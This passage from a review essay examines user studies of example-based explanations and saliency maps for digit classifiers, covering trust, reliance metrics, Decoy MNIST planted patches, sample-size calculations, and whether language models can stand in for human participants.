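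| Training 4 with the same gap | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.6, 0.02 |
| Training 4 with the same slant | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.09 |

A search by activations would pick the 4 with the same slant, at a distance of 0.4, over the 4 with the same gap, at 0.7. A search by contributions picks the 4 with the same gap, at 0.07, over the 4 with the same slant, at 0.80. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* notes that most other methods search by activations.

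In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) found that their nearest-neighbour twin agreed with the network on every MNIST test image. But participants see only the three digits the program chose. They aren't told that it chose them for the gap, so they may well notice the slant instead.

### Mistakes that look a little less wrong

Ford, Kenny and Keane tested these explanations on 349 people in two experiments, reported in *Play MNIST For Me!*. Participants judged right and wrong answers from a real network, and the researchers varied the share of wrong answers from 3 to 60 percent. For comparison, some participants saw no explanations.

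Explanations made the network's mistakes seem slightly more correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw similar digits as explanations rated the network's wrong answers 1.82 on average in one experiment and 1.40 in the other, compared with 1.62 and 1.24 for people without these explanations. The differences are 5 and 4 percent of the scale's range, and all four averages are below 2, so people still considered the answers wrong.

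These averages don't show how individual ratings changed. A rise of 0.20 could mean that one rating in five went from 1 to 2, in which case people still caught the mistakes. It could also mean that one rating in twenty went from 1 to 5, in which case people would miss one mistake in twenty that they would otherwise have caught.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) reported three studies in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. These probably include the two 2020 experiments and an earlier test with 20 percent errors, so they are better treated as a fuller account of the same evidence than as three new confirmations. The 2021 paper adds that the examples changed people's ratings of the classifier's wrong answers but had no similar effect on right ones. The difference may partly be a ceiling effect, since people who can read a digit already give right answers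 nearly the highest rating.

### Excusing the error or explaining it?

One interpretation is that the examples make errors seem more excusable. The neighbours come from the predicted class, so they always support the network's answer. For the doubtful 9, the search finds three 4s, even if the training data contain 9s that look just as similar. A viewer who also saw those 9s might judge the network much more harshly.

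The other interpretation is that the examples correctly show why the error was understandable. Some MNIST digits are so badly written that the label records little more than what the writer meant. If several training digits of almost the same shape are labelled "4", "4" was a sensible answer for a program that learned from them. A participant whose rating moves from 1 to 2 may still think the answer is wrong but see why the program gave it, and have no other scale on which to express that.

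Both could be true of different images. If people use the examples as evidence, their ratings should rise for mistakes where the neighbours resemble the digit, and stay the same or fall where the resemblance is poor. If any three digits of the predicted class are enough to persuade them, ratings should rise in both cases. An average over all mistakes can't distinguish these possibilities.

The choice of examples affects what people think of a system. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The effects of example-based explanations in a machine learning interface*, showed explanations to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a program tries to guess it. Normative explanations showed other people's drawings of the intended object, while comparative explanations showed similar drawings of other objects. When the program failed to recognise a drawing, users who received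 normative explanations felt they understood the system better and considered it more capable.

Comparative explanations did not always improve people's opinion of the program. Cai and colleagues suggest that they sometimes exposed its limitations and surprised people. This is arguably a point in their favour, because people who see a program's limitations ought to think less of it. When the network is wrong, the twin system's neighbours are closer to comparative explanations, because they come from the class the network chose. Yet people in the digit experiments became more lenient about the mistakes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured people's opinions of the system and the other measured their judgements of single answers.

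### Numerals that participants could not read

Participants in the digit experiments could check every answer themselves. To find out what happens when people can't, Ford and Keane compared MNIST with numerals from the Kannada script of southern India in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*. They recruited 96 native English speakers online. Everyone judged both scripts in separate blocks. Half of them started with MNIST and the rest with Kannada.

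The network was about 96 percent accurate on both scripts, so the researchers ran it several times to collect enough mistakes. Each block had 12 right answers and 9 wrong ones, an error rate of 43 percent. The researchers used an automated measure of visual similarity to help match the difficulty of the two sets. Participants saw each answer with three neighbours from the twin system, then rated how correct the answer was and how helpful the explanation was.

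| | MNIST, right answers | Kannada, right answers | MNIST, wrong answers | Kannada, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness, 1 to 5 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Rated helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 4.77 | 4.37 | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per image | 11.5 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Judged correctly | almost 100% | 90% | 77% | 43% |

The last row counts a rating of 4 or 5 as "correct" and 1 or 2 as "wrong", and apparently leaves out neutral ratings. People who gave Kannada mistakes a non-neutral rating therefore misjudged them more often than not. The average gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was 2.65 points for MNIST and 1.11 for Kannada.

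Participants missed far more of the Kannada mistakes than the MNIST ones, but spent no longer judging them. They also rated the examples as fairly helpful for the Kannada mistakes. Helpfulness ratings seem to have followed how easy the judgement felt, since they were highest for MNIST digits that the network had classified correctly, which participants could judge without help.

Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not make people better at spotting mistakes in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant saw examples, and people without them might have caught more or fewer of the Kannada mistakes. The experiment does show that three neighbours are not enough to make up for being unable to read the numerals. To spot a wrong Kannada answer, the viewer would have to notice a small difference between the input and three similar-looking numerals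 without knowing which differences matter. The dog-breed photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' study posed the same problem, and the comparison group in that study, which saw no neighbours, did better.

### What the trust questionnaires measure

After each block, Ford and Keane's participants filled in two questionnaires that Robert Hoffman and colleagues had developed for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each had eight statements to agree or disagree with. The trust questionnaire covers the system, including whether it is reliable and predictable and whether the person feels wary of it. The satisfaction questionnaire covers the explanations, including whether they are useful and detailed enough. Bhusal and colleagues took both of their rating statements from the satisfaction questionnaire, including the one about trusting the classification.

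Neither questionnaire showed a significant difference between MNIST and Kannada, perhaps because the network seemed about equally bad at both. People missed many more mistakes in Kannada, but they also rejected more of its right answers. By a rough count from the percentages in the table, they rejected about seven of the 21 MNIST answers and five of the 21 Kannada ones.

In the 2020 experiments, once the error rate rose above about 4 percent, people trusted the system less and judged it less correct and less reasonable. Explanations had no measurable effect on trust. Kenny sums up the later article similarly, saying that the examples made errors seem "less incorrect" but did not affect trust.

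The evidence that errors have an effect is stronger than the evidence that explanations have none. Even a single experiment with all 349 people, half of them shown explanations, would have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The two actual experiments were smaller and used several error rates, so they could easily have missed a modest change. Still, any effect of explanations must have been small compared with the effect of frequent mistakes.

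Ford and Keane describe the fall in trust as algorithmic aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Aversion is a problem when the algorithm is still better than the person. The programs in this study mostly weren't better, because people rarely misread MNIST digits, so a participant who loses trust in a program that gets 10 or 60 percent of digits wrong is judging it accurately.

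### From stated trust to reliance

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, while reliance is what people do with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means relying on an AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). People can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, so you can't tell from a trust score whether they would catch its mistakes.

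In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Two scores from this procedure, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), cover only the cases where one of the two was right at the start:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{N_{011}}{N_{011}+N_{010}},\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{N_{101}}{N_{101}+N_{100}}.$$

Each N is a number of cases, and its three digits show whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). RAIR is how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and RSR is how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

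Cau and colleagues came closest to measuring reliance with digits. Each of 659 people saw one MNIST digit with the network's answer and decided what the digit was. Some also saw three neighbours from a twin system, a Grad-CAM saliency map or a computer-written sentence about the digit's features. Half of the network's answers were wrong. Half of the digits were very hard to read, meaning that at most 40 percent of people in a preliminary test had recognised them.

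The researchers also separated the network's certain answers from its uncertain ones by running it 100 times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varied. The table shows how much each explanation multiplied the odds that a person's answer agreed with the network's, compared with no explanation. If half of the people would agree without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 3.8 raises agreement to 79 percent, and multiplying by 0.3 lowers it to 23 percent.

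| Explanation | Network sure | Network unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Sentence | No significant change | No significant change |

The neighbouring examples made people agree with the network more in both cases. When the network was sure but wrong, the examples cut the odds of a correct final answer to about an eighth of the odds without an explanation. This supports the view that examples make errors seem more acceptable. It also shows an effect beyond the ratings from Dublin, because these participants gave the wrong digit as their own answer.

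Grad-CAM maps made people disagree with the network when its confidence was high and agree when it was low, but had no significant effect on accuracy. Cau and colleagues have no explanation for this peculiar result. Participants barely noticed when the network's confidence was low. Those who saw explanations thought it was confident in about 84 percent of the high-confidence cases and 78 percent of the low-confidence ones.

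The choice of digits could be responsible for much of this. The study used 24 digits, a different eight for each kind of explanation, so the comparison for confident but wrong answers uses only two digits with neighbours and two others with Grad-CAM maps. If the two digits with neighbours happened to look more like the network's wrong answers, people would have agreed more often whatever the explanation. The statistical tests treated the 659 answers as independent and did not account for differences between digits. However, in a parallel study with 665 people and Yelp reviews, highlighted words produced the same reversal as the Grad-CAM maps. The choice of items is less likely to have produced the same result twice by chance, although the second study had the same weakness.

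The experiment also collected only one answer from each person, after the advice. Someone who agreed that a 9 was a "4" may have read it as a 4 from the start, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. People did not follow the network blindly, though. The odds of agreement were about 15 times higher when the network was right, and participants most often ranked the digit itself as the most helpful information.

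### Following the AI more, rightly or wrongly

Recent experiments outside image classification have also found that explanations tend to persuade people without making them more discerning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions. Overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

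Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly on their own and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer. When an explanation was added, accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, but confidence rose significantly, from 3.61 to 3.81. Researchers who measured only trust or satisfaction might well have judged the explanations a success.

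Highlighting text, the closest equivalent to a saliency map, seems to do less to raise or lower reliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers who saw the AI's suggestions made more mistakes on questions the AI got wrong, and highlighted passages had no notable effect on this over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis's review also lists example-based and feature-based explanations among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance. Methods that make people think before they accept an answer did better in that review.

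But examples have sometimes helped. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts an earlier pair of experiments, one with tables of personal data and one with short biographies, in which people made decisions with no explanation, with saliency or with nearest neighbours. Only the neighbours improved overall performance. With the tables, saliency did worse than no explanation. This is the reverse of what Cau and colleagues found for digits when the network was sure. One possible reason is that a neighbour in these tasks can add facts about similar people, whereas most adults already know what a 4 looks like.

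The accuracy of the AI can make mere persuasion look like good judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on following the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. If an explanation makes people follow an AI of accuracy a more often, by δ percentage points whether it is right or wrong, the share of appropriate decisions changes by

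$$\delta a-\delta(1-a)=\delta(2a-1).$$

For a δ of 10 points, the gain is 9.8 points with a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time and zero with one that is right half the time. In both cases, the share of the classifier's mistakes that people accept rises by 10 points.

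## How should a study with digits be designed?

Participants can score higher without understanding the classifier if they read the digit themselves, if the explanation leaks the label, or if it merely persuades them. The simplest way to prevent this is to give the classifier a rule that the researcher knows and that nobody would guess from reading the digit. Using Kannada numerals would also make participants rely less on reading, but with an ordinary network the researcher doesn't know exactly what they should learn.

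### Planting a rule

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, built a dataset of this kind, called Decoy MNIST. Each image has a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the patch gives away the label, because for digit y its brightness is

$$255-25y,$$

where 0 is black and 255 is white. A 0 gets a white patch, a 3 gets a light grey one (180) and a 9 gets one that is nearly black (30). In the test images, the shades are random. A small network that reached 96 percent test accuracy on ordinary MNIST reached 99.6 percent on the decoy training images but only 55 percent on the decoy test images. In one example it classified a 7 as a 3, and both the gradient and LIME revealed that the patch was responsible.

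A network that used only the patch would get about one test image in ten right, so this one must also have used the strokes. If it followed the patch on some images and classified the rest as accurately as an ordinary network would, it followed the patch on roughly half. It makes about 4,500 mistakes in 10,000 images, which is plenty to choose from, but the researcher still doesn't know whether it used the patch or the strokes on a given image. Ten shades of grey are also hard to remember, and a lone patch in a corner is so conspicuous that people may notice it without a map.

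A version for human participants could use only 3s and 8s, with a light (180) or dark (55) patch in each corner of every image. The shade of the top-left patch would depend on the label, and the other three shades would be random. The researcher would also swap the digit for the other one in, say, 40 percent of the training images, without changing the label, so that the top-left patch predicts the label better than the digit does. The network should then learn to answer "3" when that patch is light and "8" when it is dark. To check, the researcher can change the top-left patch, the digit and the other patches one at a time and see which changes alter the answer.

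A saliency map can then show participants which corner they need to look at. It doesn't reveal the label, because the highlight is in the same place for both answers. Participants still have to work out which shade goes with which answer.

### A small test with birds and frogs

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) reports an analogous test with photographs. Each image had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. The researchers trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. For the second, they replaced the picture with one from the other class 60 percent of the time. This network was 98 percent accurate given only the caption and 50 percent accurate given only the picture, so they could be fairly confident that it relied on the caption.

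Sixteen people each did eight tasks, one for every combination of two networks and four explanations. In each task, they saw an image whose picture and caption agreed, along with the network's answer and a saliency map, and had to infer whether the network relied on the picture or the caption.

| Explanation | Accuracy of participants | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.38 |
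| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Optimised explanation | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Infidelity is the paper's own measure of how unfaithful a map is. If Φ is the map, f is the network's score and I is a change subtracted from the image x, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the drop in the score that the map predicts, and the rest is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, and the optimised explanation is the map that minimises it.

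With 16 people and two networks, there were only 32 answers per explanation. The four accuracies correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers. Random guessing would give 16, with a standard error of nearly 3, so people did no better than chance with the first three maps. The fourth map's lead is too large to be luck, but its method had an unfair advantage. The researchers optimised only this method for changes that remove the whole left or right half of the image, so only it had information about where the two regions lay.

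Yeh and colleagues state this openly and suggest that a caption detector could find the regions in other cases. They conclude that infidelity generally agrees with the human results, but three of the four methods were at chance, so that conclusion depends mostly on the fourth. In a digit study, a method given the patch locations would have the same advantage, so the researcher should give them to every method or to none. LIME could gain this advantage by accident if the patches it switches off happened to match the grey squares.

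### Training, testing and measuring

The rest of the procedure can largely follow Baer and colleagues, whose participants took a median of about 12 minutes. After a comprehension check, a program randomly assigns each person to one of three groups. One group sees no maps, another sees real maps, and the third sees uninformative maps that look just as convincing as the real ones. The researcher makes the uninformative maps by moving the highlight to a random corner for each image.

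The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) notes that most experiments do not thoroughly check beforehand that their explanations are faithful, so they may measure only a placebo effect. The third group's uninformative maps show how large that effect is. The researcher should still check the real maps before recruiting anyone, since a gradient map can fade out when the network is very sure of its answer.

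In the training phase, all participants predict the classifier's answer for 20 images and see its actual answer after each one. Two of the groups also see a map with every image. Everyone then predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new images, without maps or feedback. In both phases, the top-left patch agrees with the digit in half of the images, so the classifier is right half of the time. Someone who only reads the digits, always contradicts them, or always answers "3" will therefore score 50 percent.

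People may not learn much even from very informative maps. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people with machine-learning experience whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer. One group saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers had drawn by simple rules to strongly indicate the right answer. People scored 68.1 percent with these maps visible during the test and 56.9 percent without maps, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The groups were tiny, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants also interpreted the oracle maps in widely varying ways, so researchers should ask people in a pilot what they think the highlighting means.

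The main outcome is the share of a participant's 20 test predictions that match the classifier's answers. The researcher should register this outcome and the planned comparisons before collecting data. Participants can also describe the classifier's rule in their own words, which measures something slightly different. Of the 23 people who predicted best with Baer and colleagues' perfect heatmaps, only 12 named the right pattern. Ratings should be a secondary outcome. Baer and colleagues took theirs from a widely used satisfaction questionnaire that, they note, nobody has validated psychometrically.

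If maps make no significant difference, they may still have a useful benefit that the study had too few participants to detect. Baer and colleagues chose a margin in advance, ten percentage points or two errors in 20, and tested whether their data could rule out a larger drop in accuracy. A digit study can test for gains in the same way, which would allow it to conclude, if the data support it, that the maps improve accuracy by less than ten points.

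A planted patch is an easy case for saliency maps, like the snow behind the wolves in the study by Colin and colleagues. If maps help here, they can direct people to a clue they would otherwise overlook, but they still may not help with an ambiguous 9, where people already look at the right strokes. If maps don't help even with a planted patch, it would be hard to argue that they help people predict ordinary digit classifiers.

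### How many people?

In the study of cats and horses by Alqaraawi and colleagues, maps improved accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. To plan a study that could detect a gain of that size, the researcher needs to know how much people's scores vary. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the gain, each of two groups needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the gain is real. With a standard deviation of 11 points, roughly what the earlier study implies,

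$$n=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 121}{5.6^2}\approx 60.$$

The earlier study had about 32 people with maps and 32 without. By the same reasoning, it had only about an even chance of detecting a real gain of 5.6 points.

Even 60 per group is probably too few. Someone who has a 60 percent chance of getting each of 20 questions right will have a score that varies by luck alone, with a standard deviation of

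$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{20}}\approx 11\text{ points}.$$

A standard deviation of 11 therefore allows for almost no differences between people. Baer and colleagues also used 20 test questions, and the standard deviations in their four groups ranged from 12.5 to 23.7 points. The spread was greatest with perfect heatmaps, because some people worked out the rule and others never did. A planted patch would probably divide people in the same way.

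| Standard deviation | People per group for a gain of 5.6 points | People per group for a gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60 | 20 |
| 12.5 | 80 | 25 |
| 18 | 160 | 50 |
| 23.7 | 280 | 90 |

A planted rule should allow larger gains than photographs of horses, so ten points is a reasonable target. The researcher will want to compare the real maps with both no maps and uninformative maps. Testing each comparison at 2.5 percent, to allow for two chances of a false positive, raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.24. With a standard deviation of 18, each of the three groups then needs about 62 people, or 186 in total. Doubling the number of test questions would reduce the variation that comes from luck, but would only cut each group to about 50 people.

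### Why the answers are not independent

With 62 people per group and 20 test questions each, every group provides 1,240 answers, but these amount to fewer than 1,240 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who has worked out the rule will get nearly all the questions right, so their last ten answers add little to the first ten.

The study by Im and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In another task, choosing the better of two networks, they report an accuracy of 67.8 percent without maps, with a margin of error of 9.7 points. That is almost exactly the margin for 90 independent answers, but the published percentages suggest that six people gave 15 answers each. If those people differed as much as Baer's participants typically did, with a standard deviation of 18 points, the margin should have been about 19 points. Baer and colleagues avoided the mistake of treating one person's answers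 as independent by comparing one score per person.

Answers to the same image are also related. If a stray mark makes one patch look lighter than it is, most participants will get that image wrong. Showing every group the same images largely cancels out such differences in difficulty, but not differences in how much the maps help. In the experiment by Yang, Folke and Shafto, maps made predictions worse for some photographs, so another selection could have produced quite a different average.

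A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of dependence. For person j and image i, let p_ij be the probability of a correct prediction, and let m_j be 1 if the person trained with real maps and 0 if not. The model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 m_j+u_j+v_i+w_i m_j.$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct prediction, and β₁ is the average effect of the maps, which the study is meant to estimate. The other terms describe variation around it: u_j is how good this person is at the task, v_i is how easy this image is, and w_i is how much more or less than average the maps help with this image. The model treats these three as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each one varies. If people or images vary a lot, the margin of error for β₁ becomes wider. (A second term like β₁ would cover the group with uninformative maps.)

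Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the images. Suppose the benefit of the maps varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 images, this variation alone gives the average benefit a standard error of 15/√20, or about 3.4 points. With 200 images, it falls to about 1.1. So the researcher should prepare a large pool and give each person a different random selection of 20, ten that the classifier got right and ten that it got wrong. Preparing a large pool takes little extra work with digits, because a program can add patches to any number of them.

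### Can a program stand in for the participants?

A study with 186 people can test only a few kinds of map, so researchers have looked for ways to choose the most promising ones beforehand. Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). A SimEval trains an algorithm, called an agent, to give the answer that participants would have to give, using the information they would see, such as the input and its explanation. The researchers then test the agent on new cases. If it does much better with one explanation than with another, the first contains more usable information for the task.

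The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks, all using tables of attributes or similar data instead of images. The first was forward simulation, with human results taken from *Evaluating Explainable AI*. The second, a form of counterfactual simulation, was to say whether a model's output would rise if one attribute increased. The third was to detect whether someone had filled gaps in the training data with an average value. For the last two, the researchers recruited 20 people per explanation, who answered 15 questions with feedback and then 15 without. In the table, the agents for the first two tasks had 16 training examples. Anchors is a method that gives conditions under which the answer should stay the same, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each attribute.

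| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

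The agents put the explanations in the same order as people did, apart from one tie, but the size of the effects was less predictable. In the second task, LIME raised the agent's accuracy by 39 points and people's by 21. The order of the other three rows in that task may be luck, since people's scores on them did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people, and that agents lack the cognitive biases that affect human judgement.

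Those biases are a large part of the problem with digits. An agent predicts that a 3 will be called a "3" only if it has learned to from its training examples. It would also learn an arbitrary code, as L2X's predictor did. A SimEval is therefore better for ruling maps out than for choosing the best ones. If an agent can't use the maps to find the right corner, people probably can't either. The agent should train on about as many images as participants see, because with thousands of examples it could learn the patch rule without any maps.

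Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they might share some human habits that a SimEval lacks. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the materials from a study of two kinds of written explanation. The two best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes. The models did best when predicting an AI's output and worst when rating their own confidence.

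*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extended this approach to 14 models, most of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, and five human studies. The rank correlation between the models' results and the human ones averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for the worst model to 0.88 for the best. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three has a 50 percent chance of a correlation of at least 0.5. None of the studies asked participants to predict a classifier's answers from saliency maps on images.

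The paper also gives a condition under which a stand-in is certain to rank two explanations correctly. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average human scores, and the stand-in's averages are off by ε₁ and ε₂, the order is safe when

$$|\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2|<|\mu_1-\mu_2|.$$

A model can make large errors in predicting people's accuracy and still rank the two explanations correctly, as long as its errors are about the same for both. But if maps improve human accuracy by 5.6 points, the two errors must differ by less than 5.6 points, and checking that requires running the human study.

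Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem when they asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. Half of the classifiers' answers were wrong, so a model that always gave the correct label would have scored 50 percent. On several datasets, models that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70 percent, presumably because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly, and explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

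The researchers then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the models could not answer from general knowledge. The best explanation was now a dummy that revealed which class each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in every test, along with extra classifier errors and tasks that the models can't easily solve themselves. They used fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may make better use of explanations, though they are also better at solving the task directly.

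For the study with patches, researchers could use a language model that accepts images to help find confusing instructions or compare several designs before recruiting participants. The model would be a poor substitute for the group without maps, because Decoy MNIST has been in the research literature for years. A model trained on that literature may flag the patches as suspicious from the first image, which few human participants would do.
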